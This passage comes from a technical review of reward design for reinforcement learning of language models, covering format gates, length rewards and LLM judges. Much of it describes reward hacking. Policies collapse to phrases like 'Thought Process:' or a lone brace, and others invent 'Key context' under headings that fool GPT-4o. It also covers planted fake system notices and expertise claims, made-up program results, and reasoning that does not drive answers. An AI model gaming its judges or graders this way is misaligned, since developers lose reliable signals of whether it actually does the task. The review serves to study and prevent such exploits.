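A smaller model trained with equal weights reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. For the 7B model, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The weight has to be low enough to offset the difference in difficulty between length and correctness, and a developer can't easily tell in advance how low that is.

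They then made the length reward conditional on a correct answer. The table shows accuracy, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, plain sum | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, plain sum | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
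| AMC | 82.9% (57.2%) | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| Minerva | 49.8% (41.8%) | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 58.2% (60.6%) | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

Training with the plain sum made the model less accurate on AIME than it was before. Conditioning recovered part of that loss with GRPO, and with GDPO it raised accuracy above the starting level. Averaged over the five tests, conditioning didn't change GRPO's accuracy, which stayed at 68.3%, but it raised GDPO's from 68.9% to 70.3%. Most of GDPO's average gain comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points.

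Conditioning also made the weights work as intended. Once only correct answers could earn the length reward, lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

These results apply only partly to format checks. A limit of 4,000 tokens can reduce accuracy because hard problems need long reasoning. Putting a box around the answer takes only a few tokens and shouldn't make the answer worse. A format bonus is therefore less likely to reduce accuracy directly, although it can still use training updates that could have improved correctness.

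### Strict gates and weak models

The main drawback of multiplying the checks is that policies that rarely pass the gates get little training signal. Suppose 5% of a weak policy's outputs are well formed, and 20% of its answers are correct regardless of format. Each output then has a 1% chance of a reward, and 92% of groups of eight contain no success and so provide no signal. If the program could read every answer and rewarded only correctness, just 17% of groups would contain no success.

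Better algorithms don't solve this. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the base model never solved. Two of them estimate the value of intermediate steps, and the researchers trained these about five times as long as the others. None of the four received a reward or learned the task. All four methods succeeded on an easier version, which the base model solved about 20% of the time.

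Fang and colleagues ran into this problem when they started reinforcement learning from a model that had only been pre-trained. Formatting errors and wrong labels kept the rewards at zero or below, and the policy stagnated. They solved this by first fine-tuning the model on responses from OpenAI's o1, which wrote eight for each of 10,155 puzzles. They kept 3,912 examples in which the format and every label were correct.

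Before any training, 4% of Llama 3.1-8B's outputs were correctly formatted. Qwen2.5-7B reached 94% but never labelled a whole batch of cells correctly. The requirement that every label be right was therefore the bigger obstacle for Qwen, and a format bonus could have helped little with it.

Yan and colleagues also consider prior fine-tuning necessary, and argue that without it the reward would be sparse and noisy. But when they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a model without the fine-tuning, the reward rose at first and later collapsed in both runs. That looks like unstable training rather than a lack of signal.

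Strict format gates also hurt models that do get rewards, because some correct answers fail the gates. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 to any output in the wrong format, using base models. Under the strict rule, the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B quickly grew longer without getting better. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its performance suffered later in training. The paper explains that many base models can't follow the format at first, so the rule penalizes correct attempts. It recommends keeping answers checkable and otherwise leaving the policy free to explore.

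The eight-output group shows how this happens. With Cell-o1's values, the correct answer with a repeated tag gets an advantage of −1.05, while the three well-formed wrong answers get +0.15. The update therefore makes a right answer less likely and wrong ones slightly more likely. Multiplying the checks is milder because all four answers get −0.54. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tested a penalty of −1 rather than a gate that returns 0, so its results probably overstate the harm that multiplying would do. They also don't explain why Qwen, which already followed the format, did worse later.

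*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports more success with base models. Its reward checks only whether the answer is correct, with no format bonus, yet the policy learned the format early in training. The program reads the answer from between the answer tags, so an answer outside them earns nothing. This effectively multiplies the correctness check by a format check made during extraction. It worked because the prompt already led the base model to produce well-formed outputs with high probability. A model that produced the format only 5% of the time would have earned too little reward to learn from.

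### Whether a separate format bonus is redundant

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* also reports that more complicated rewards were unnecessary in preliminary experiments and could leave room for reward hacking. Yan and colleagues argue most fully against a separate format bonus. In their system, a program has to extract each summary from the output to build the next prompt. If the format is wrong, the reasoning stops before the model reaches a final answer, and the task reward is close to zero. The task reward therefore already trains the model to follow the format. They add that a bonus might steer training towards matching a template and away from better reasoning. Their argument is based on the system's design, and they don't test it against a version with a bonus.

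Tan and colleagues have a simpler reason for leaving out the format reward. Their model already follows the format well enough after fine-tuning. The algebra supports this choice, because a bonus has no effect on the normalized advantages when every output in a group is well formed. When almost all of them are, the bonus mostly punishes the rare exception. For example, in a group where every answer is wrong, the only output with a broken tag gets an advantage of −2.47.

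The argument is weaker at the start of training. A policy that rarely passes the gates gets almost no signal from the product, whereas a bonus gives it something to learn from. Fine-tuning on well-formed examples also solves this problem, without leaving a permanent bonus for form in the reward. If fine-tuning isn't possible, a developer could use a bonus or a graded tag score until most outputs pass, then switch to the product.

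The task reward teaches only the format that the program needs to find the answer, such as the box in the pump example. The program can grade "180 minutes" even if the reasoning section is empty. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment without format checks, the reward for correct choices was not enough to preserve the written analysis. A gate can require a non-empty reasoning section without rewarding format alone.

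## How models learn to exploit the judge during training

A judge's blind spots affect training only if the policy happens to produce an output that exploits them, which the reward can then reinforce. Tests in which researchers supply the exploit therefore can't show whether training will go wrong. In four published cases, the judge's reward diverged from the real quality of the outputs during training. None of these runs used a full set of structural gates.

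### Outputs that shrank to an opening phrase

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. An output received a reward of 1 if the judge returned YES and 0 if it returned NO. They used REINFORCE, an older training algorithm that, like GRPO, makes rewarded outputs more likely.

During the run, the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, rose sharply. Training included a small penalty for this drift, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

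The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the remaining outputs were variations on the second phrase. The judge rated about 90% of these outputs correct. The run looked successful by reward alone, but the output length revealed the problem.

### Symbols and gibberish

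*From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a collapse that took longer to appear. The researchers used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, with rewards from the hybrid verifier described earlier. One of the judges, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was a small model that they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning seemed to have made it a better judge. On answers that the rules reject, its recall rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 68% to 73%.

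As an independent check, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Its score stayed close to the training reward for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged, while GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run. By then the policy was submitting the lone symbols and gibberish described earlier.

The same judge failed on two other training sets. The table shows the policy's test scores with different rewards. The first two rows show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

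| Training set | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier | Reward and check diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | about iteration 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | iteration 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about iteration 200 |

The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out most of the damage. A developer who trained to the end would have had a much worse model.

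Training with the untuned version of the judge led to a better result on DeepScaleR, 57.3, with no sign of hacking, even though this judge accepts many adversarial answers in static tests. The study suggests that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit those weaknesses. A later experiment by Lyu and colleagues points to another explanation, that the policy too rarely produced something this judge would accept.

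### Headings and invented context

The third exploit looks much more like a real answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In the one run that went wrong, Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. GPT-4o compared each output with the reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Only outputs labelled correct earned a reward.

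Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers judged correct jumped from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. The second jump looked suspicious because training on HotpotQA can hardly teach a model the obscure facts needed for SimpleQA.

Su then checked whether the outputs contained the reference answer or its main words. On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the outputs correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7%, but only 16.0% contained the reference, so most of the answers it accepted on both datasets were wrong. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o's score on the final SimpleQA sample is so much lower than the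 95% in the training curve.

The policy had learned a style that showed in its HotpotQA outputs, which were longer than those from other runs and used more headings, bold text and bullet points. Headings appeared in 59% of them, compared with at most 22% in any other run. In 55%, a section called "Key context" gave invented background, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

To test whether the style alone could raise the score, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, then had the GPT-4o judge grade them again. Su repeated the reformatting with a newer OpenAI model. The table shows the share of answers judged correct.

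| Model and test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| After the faulty run, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| After the faulty run, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's score by 7 to 15 percentage points. For the model from the faulty run, three of the four scores fell slightly, which fits Su's view that this model had already learned the style the judge scores highest. But the fourth rose by 10 points, about as much as the untrained model's score did.

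Part of the gain in this test may have come from better answers, because the reformatting models could have corrected mistakes. Both store far more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model, and the post includes no check that they changed only the format. The comparison with the reference answers doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

GPT-4o could write at most ten tokens per verdict in this run, so the policy can't have exploited it by influencing a long explanation, as it may have done with R1-Distill-Verifier. Good presentation can still mislead a judge that writes only its verdict.

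### Code that a small judge approved

The fourth case comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), a mostly optimistic study of faulty rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. A judge read the code without running the tests, and the reward was the share of tests it predicted the code would pass. As an independent check, the researchers ran the real tests on 90 other problems.

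With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's real score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the reward came from the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more failures.

This looks like reward hacking, but the evidence is weaker than in the other cases. Plesner and colleagues trained only one policy per judge and didn't identify a specific exploit. They also compared the judge's scores on training problems with real test results on different problems, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of problems.

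### Predicting the first exploit

In all four cases, the researchers discovered the problem after training had gone wrong. Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict it. Their prediction uses two measurements taken before training. A pattern's propensity is how often the starting policy produces it, and the judge's false positive rate is how often the judge accepts it as a correct answer. The product of the two is the pattern's exposure:

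exposure = propensity × false positive rate

Multiplying a pattern's exposure by the number of outputs per training step gives its expected number of rewards per step. Suppose a step has 256 outputs. If the policy writes only "{" in 2.46% of outputs and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, the pattern receives about 4.3 rewards per step. If the policy writes "Thought process:" in 0.66% of outputs and the judge accepts it 86% of the time, that pattern receives about 1.5. The policy should therefore learn to exploit "{" first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

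This idea was difficult to test because only 19 of the 174,760 outputs from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, matched any of the 14 patterns in the study. At that rate, the policy would earn less than 0.03 rewards per step from all 14 patterns combined, even if the judge accepted every match.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples. Most were the policy's own correct answers, but some answers were replaced with strings like "{". Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. The judge's false positive rate for each pattern stayed the same, so they could isolate the effect of the policy's propensity to produce it.

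The 36 main runs used GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine more tested three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps. At each step, the policy made eight attempts at each of 32 problems.

Every ten training steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice, and a rule-based checker that didn't affect the reward identified the wrong answers. For each pattern, the evaluation measured the share of outputs that used the pattern and gave a wrong answer that the judge accepted. A pattern counted as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

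### What exposure predicted

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

A second comparison covers all patterns in the 24 runs with the four original judges, including patterns that the policy never exploited. The test is how often a measure gives an exploited pattern a higher score than an unexploited one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Exposure was right 97.4% of the time, the false positive rate 93.7% and propensity 84.7%. The false positive rate alone therefore provides most of the predictive power, and propensity mainly helps distinguish between patterns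 that the judge often accepts.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than guessing, at 37.9%. The two judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness* show why. R1-Distill-Verifier is more accurate than the untuned model it came from, but it accepts "{" far more often. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the untuned model in one. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so the difference came from the judge.

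Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, probably because a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. The first exploited patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began. In the main runs, models exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues derived this threshold from the four original judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of the 9 runs with other judges.

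The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would include by accident. So the researchers ran six further tests, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8% of the data. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false positive rate.

The patterns in the table include a claim of expertise ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct"), an explanation that promises a proof without giving one, and a fake system notice. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the pattern named first.

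| Judge | Planted patterns | Propensity | False positive rate | Expected rewards per step | First exploited | Exploited later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of expertise, mock explanation | 2.13%, 0.59% | 61%, 90% | 3.33, 1.35 | claim of expertise, step 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of expertise, mock explanation | 2.16%, 0.39% | 61%, 90% | 3.37, 0.89 | claim of expertise, step 50 | mock explanation, step 70 |
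| Qwen2.5-7B | "{", "Thought process:" | 2.46%, 0.66% | 69%, 86% | 4.33, 1.46 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{", "Thought process:" | 2.58%, 0.56% | 69%, 86% | 4.55, 1.24 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mock explanation, fake system notice | 1.40%, 1.87% | 90%, 30% | 3.23, 1.43 | mock explanation, step 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mock explanation, fake system notice | 1.59%, 2.02% | 90%, 30% | 3.66, 1.55 | mock explanation, step 50 | none |

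Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions based on exposure, which were correct in all six runs. They also predicted the range of training steps in which each exploit would appear. All six appeared in the first half of their predicted ranges.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time. It never did so on easy problems, which the starting policy solved about 76% of the time, even when a pattern had an expected 9.4 rewards per step. The judges were equally strict on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns.

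The difference comes from GRPO, which scores each output relative to its group. On hard problems, the more vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all outputs, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted almost two-thirds, so the same exploit got only 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers estimate that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would shrink the gap only slightly.

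A pattern can even lose ground while it earns rewards. If the judge accepts it 30% of the time but accepts 65% of the policy's other outputs, the pattern does worse than the average and training makes it rarer. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested a score that takes the average into account:

propensity × (false positive rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts. This score also identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs, and it was better at predicting that patterns on easy problems would not be exploited. In the comparison of exploited and unexploited patterns, it was right 99.3% of the time.

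The hard and easy sets also contained different mixes of two datasets, so they differed in more than difficulty. The gap in advantage remained when the researchers looked only at problems from one dataset, but they did not repeat the training with that restriction.

### Masking a pattern and later takeovers

A developer who discovers an exploit might add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one pattern masked, so that it always earned a reward of 0. In two runs, they masked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before, as exposure had predicted. In the other two, mentioned earlier, they masked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it switched to another.

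Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in one of those two runs. In the other, it predicted the fake system notice, but the policy exploited the claim of expertise instead. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems, barely above the 26% of the starting policy's outputs that it accepted overall. It accepted the claim of expertise about 61% of the time. The score that takes the average into account correctly ranked the claim of expertise above the notice, but it also predicted the wrong pattern because it ranked the mock explanation first.

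The false positive rate predicted none of the four results. This overstates how poor a predictor it is, because the researchers deliberately picked runs in which it and exposure gave different predictions, so it had to be wrong whenever exposure was right.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit a second pattern, which the judge always accepted more often than the first. In the first run with "{" and "Thought process:", the policy began to exploit "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all outputs, so both patterns did better than average, and "{" spread faster because it was more common. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and a lone "{" lost its advantage. "Thought process:" still did better than average, with an acceptance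 rate of 86%, and had replaced "{" by the end of training.

This can happen only if the policy still produces the second pattern. In the first run in the table, the mock explanation had a higher false positive rate than the claim of expertise, but the policy stopped producing it before it could take over. A developer who wants to predict how a long run will end should therefore look at the false positive rate as well as exposure.

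### How far the exposure result reaches

The study used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The reward came only from the judge, so the policy never had to satisfy a format check. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy, so they are less independent than 12 runs with separate starting points would be.

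Planting higher doses led to more exploitation, though the trend just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The biggest limitation is that the patterns were planted, so the experiment shows what happens once a pattern is reasonably common but not how often a policy would come up with one unaided. The detectors also looked for only 14 known patterns, so they would have missed the headings and invented context that fooled GPT-4o.

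In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy found exploits that no one had planted. This may be partly because it trained on far more outputs. It produced 8,192 per iteration, or about 3.7 million before the reward and the independent check diverged, while a whole run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800. A pattern too rare to appear in the shorter run could have appeared many times in the longer one.

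### Which gates would have blocked the exploits

These runs didn't use the product reward with all three gates, so we can only infer the gates' effect. The gates would have stopped some of the exploits in the form they took here.

"Thought Process:" alone fails every gate, as do the patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted and the empty outputs in the experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite. Those empty outputs came to dominate the policy's outputs within about 170 steps. With gates, the policy would have had to write something that the judge accepted.

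The format gates stop only some of the symbols and gibberish described in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Bare strings fail the box gate, but if the policy puts them in a box, the result depends on the parser. The `find_boxes` function shown earlier counts braces, so a lone "{" inside a box happens to prevent the box from closing, and G3 returns 0. A boxed comma or a boxed string of random letters would pass.

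No structural gate would have stopped the headings and invented context. For the pump question, a policy could write a short calculation in the reasoning section and put this in the answer section:

> **Key context:** Industrial tanks of this type fill at a constant rate under standard pressure.
>
> **Final answer:** `\boxed{18 minutes}`

A response with these headings can still have perfect tags, text in both sections and a boxed answer, so all three gates return 1. Showing the judge only the contents of the box would hide the headings, but the gate alone doesn't restrict what the judge sees.

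The code experiment hints at the same problem. Its reward setup penalized outputs without a Python code block, but the code inside a block can still have faults that only running the tests reveals.

Gates could also change which exploits a policy learns. Under the product reward, only outputs that pass the gates can earn a reward, and a new policy probably writes "Thought process:" in a box far less often than it writes the bare words. Exploitation might therefore start later or not at all. But strict gates also make rewards rarer while the policy is still learning the format, so an exploit that passes them has a larger advantage, as it does on hard problems. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

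### Why random errors do less damage

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper seems to contradict all this. In their main experiment, they started with accurate test results and, with a certain probability, reversed every result for all the outputs in a group, so that failed tests counted as passed and vice versa.

With reward error rates of up to 20%, Qwen3 8B's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of its score with accurate rewards. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The 95% confidence interval at 20% is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The penalty for a missing code block was also always accurate, so part of the improvement from training may have come from learning the format.

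The mathematics explains why the policy can tolerate these errors. Reversing all the rewards in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If A is the correct advantage and p the probability of a reversal, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With p = 0.3, this is 0.4A. The average update still points in the right direction but is weaker. At p = 0.5, the signal from the tests disappears. (GRPO's clipping rule makes the real updates deviate somewhat from this formula.)

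Judges usually make mistakes on individual outputs rather than getting a whole group backwards, and individual mistakes do more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual outputs, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing every result in 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. Most of these comparisons involve only a few runs.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the policy saw a problem, so a wording that earned a reward by luck had no better chance the next time. They say these experiments don't represent lasting blind spots in a judge.

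When a judge makes the same error consistently, training keeps rewarding the policy for exploiting it. R1-Distill-Verifier accepts "{" on 63% of problems. On hard problems, judges accept about a fifth of the policy's early outputs, so writing a brace is rewarded about three times as often as trying to solve the problem, and every update pushes the policy toward the brace. Jinyan Su's case shows how consistent such errors can be. GPT-4o graded the faulty run's outputs five times and gave 95 to 97% of them the same grade every time, so asking it again would have corrected very little.

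Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with answers that a program can check exactly, and building specific errors into the checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training. Accepting any output that contained a certain word did more damage, and how much depended on the word. According to figures in Gupta and Joshi's review, the final share of correct answers was 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" triggered a reward and 0.6% when "python" did.

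A model can begin with "Certainly!" and still calculate correctly. With that word, the model stopped improving because nearly every output already earned the reward. With "python", the model used the word by writing a program it couldn't run and making up the result, so the reward taught it to stop calculating.

A lower initial error rate in the checker didn't guarantee a better policy either. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, whether they were too high or too low. Another accepted them only if they were off in one particular direction. The second made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy trained with it ended up worse, probably because the reward consistently pushed its answers in that direction.

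Repeatable rejections of correct answers did much less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers, and its arithmetic improved too.

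## Well-formed, correct outputs with no better reasoning

A policy can reason badly and still earn the full product reward, even with an accurate judge, if its tags are intact and its answer is right. The gates check only the form and J checks only the answer, so no factor depends on whether one step follows from another. A lucky guess at the pump question therefore earns as much as doing the division.

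Reasoning does affect the reward indirectly. When the form is right and the judge is accurate, the expected reward of a piece of reasoning is the chance that it leads to the right answer:

E(R | reasoning) = P(correct answer | reasoning)

Dividing volume by rate gives the right answer for every tank, while guessing rarely does, so training over thousands of problems favours division. But two ways of reasoning that reach the right answer equally often get the same reward, even if one of them is invalid. A real calculation also gets no more reward than text the policy wrote to fit an answer it had already settled on.

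### Right answers from invalid steps

*ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a picture question about magnets. The picture showed the first pair with their south poles facing each other. The model treated them as attracting but still chose the correct option.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how common "flawed positives" are, meaning correct outputs with at least one logically invalid step. They used Qwen3-32B to judge the steps and found flaws in 20 to 40% of three models' correct outputs on a set of mathematics problems. The figure is rough because judging steps is hard. Several other models they tried as judges flagged trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction.

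They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct outputs with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and that share stays at 30%, correct outputs with sound reasoning rise from 28% to 42% of all outputs, and those with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 18%. Training increased both in proportion, as one would expect from a reward that scores them the same.

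### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Reasoning can also be valid and have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning short. They kept only the first k of its T tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had originally given. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning, is

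CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives "180 minutes" a probability of 96% before it has reasoned about the pump and 97% afterwards, CIR is close to 0 and the calculation is decoration.

A second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. A program deletes the answer from it, and GPT-4o mini then predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't.

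Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, using rewards from rule-based answer checks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On one task that asks for a series of matrix operations, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

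They also trained models to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher than the ones that reasoned. Where either measure ended higher, the reasoning models were 18 points ahead. A low CIR therefore isn't a problem if the task doesn't require reasoning, but it does mean that the developer shouldn't credit the reasoning for the higher score.

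### Training on format and length alone

If a reward for correct answers can raise accuracy without improving the reasoning, a reward that ignores correctness might do so too. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested this by training models on mathematics problems without using the reference answers. Their format reward F is 1 if a program can parse the final answer as well-formed mathematics, and 0 otherwise. The length reward L depends on x, the output's length as a share of the maximum:

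L = 1 − (1 − 2x)² if x ≤ 0.5

L = 1 − 2(2x − 1)² if x > 0.5

The length term L peaks at 1 when an output is half the maximum length. It is 0.75 at a quarter of the maximum, 0.5 at three quarters and −1 at the full length. A well-formed output gets a reward of 1 + L, and a malformed one gets at most 0. A well-formed solution of ideal length therefore gets 2 whether its answer for the pump is 180 minutes or 18.

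The study compared this reward with two others, one for format alone and one for matching the reference answer. All training runs used GRPO with eight outputs per problem. The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests (AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023). The last column, calculated from these scores, gives the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

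| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length | Format gain as share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (further trained) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
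| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

With the 7B Qwen model, the format reward and the correctness reward produced nearly the same curve for the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only model stopped improving.

Xin and colleagues stress that training on format and length together always reached over 90% of the score from training on correct answers, but that ratio includes what the model could already do before training. If we count only the improvement from training, the share is 78% for the largest Qwen model, 85% for Llama and 88% for Mathstral. The 7B model scored higher when trained on format and length than on correct answers, but this lead is fragile because more than half of it comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved 10 of 30 problems instead of 8.

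Memorized test answers can't easily explain the results. On three tests described in the paper as uncontaminated, the 7B model's average rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format reward, 16.3 with the correctness reward, and 18.8 with the format and length reward.

More likely, the model could already solve many of the problems but often failed to give a readable answer. In a separate comparison on MATH-500, format-only training raised the share of well-formed answers by 9.0 points and the share of correct ones by 8.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own well-formed outputs, with no check of correctness, did about as well. Given 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once, and no reward changed that figure by more than 0.4 points. On AIME 2024, however, rewarding correct answers raised the equivalent figure from 63.3% to 73.3%, or three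 more problems, while the other two rewards added only one.

The length reward also led the model to write more words like "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", especially on hard problems. Xin and colleagues interpret this as deeper thinking, but they also found outputs that kept switching approaches until they failed, and others that repeated phrases, possibly as a way to collect the length reward. With a correctness reward plus a simpler reward that rose linearly with length, 52.9% of outputs hit the length limit by step 54.

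### How much of a gain to credit to reasoning

These results make it risky to attribute a higher test score to better reasoning. Under the product reward, the score can rise because the policy boxes its answers more reliably, because it more often picks an answer it could already reach, or because it solves problems it couldn't solve before. A format-only run helps separate the first cause from the other two. For the 7B Qwen model, format alone produced 15.0 of the 16.4 points gained by training on correct answers, leaving 1.4 points for what the reference answers added. For Mathstral, the reference answers added 5.2 of the 9.3 points. The separation isn't clean, since outputs also became shorter and less repetitive in the early steps, which may have improved the reasoning.

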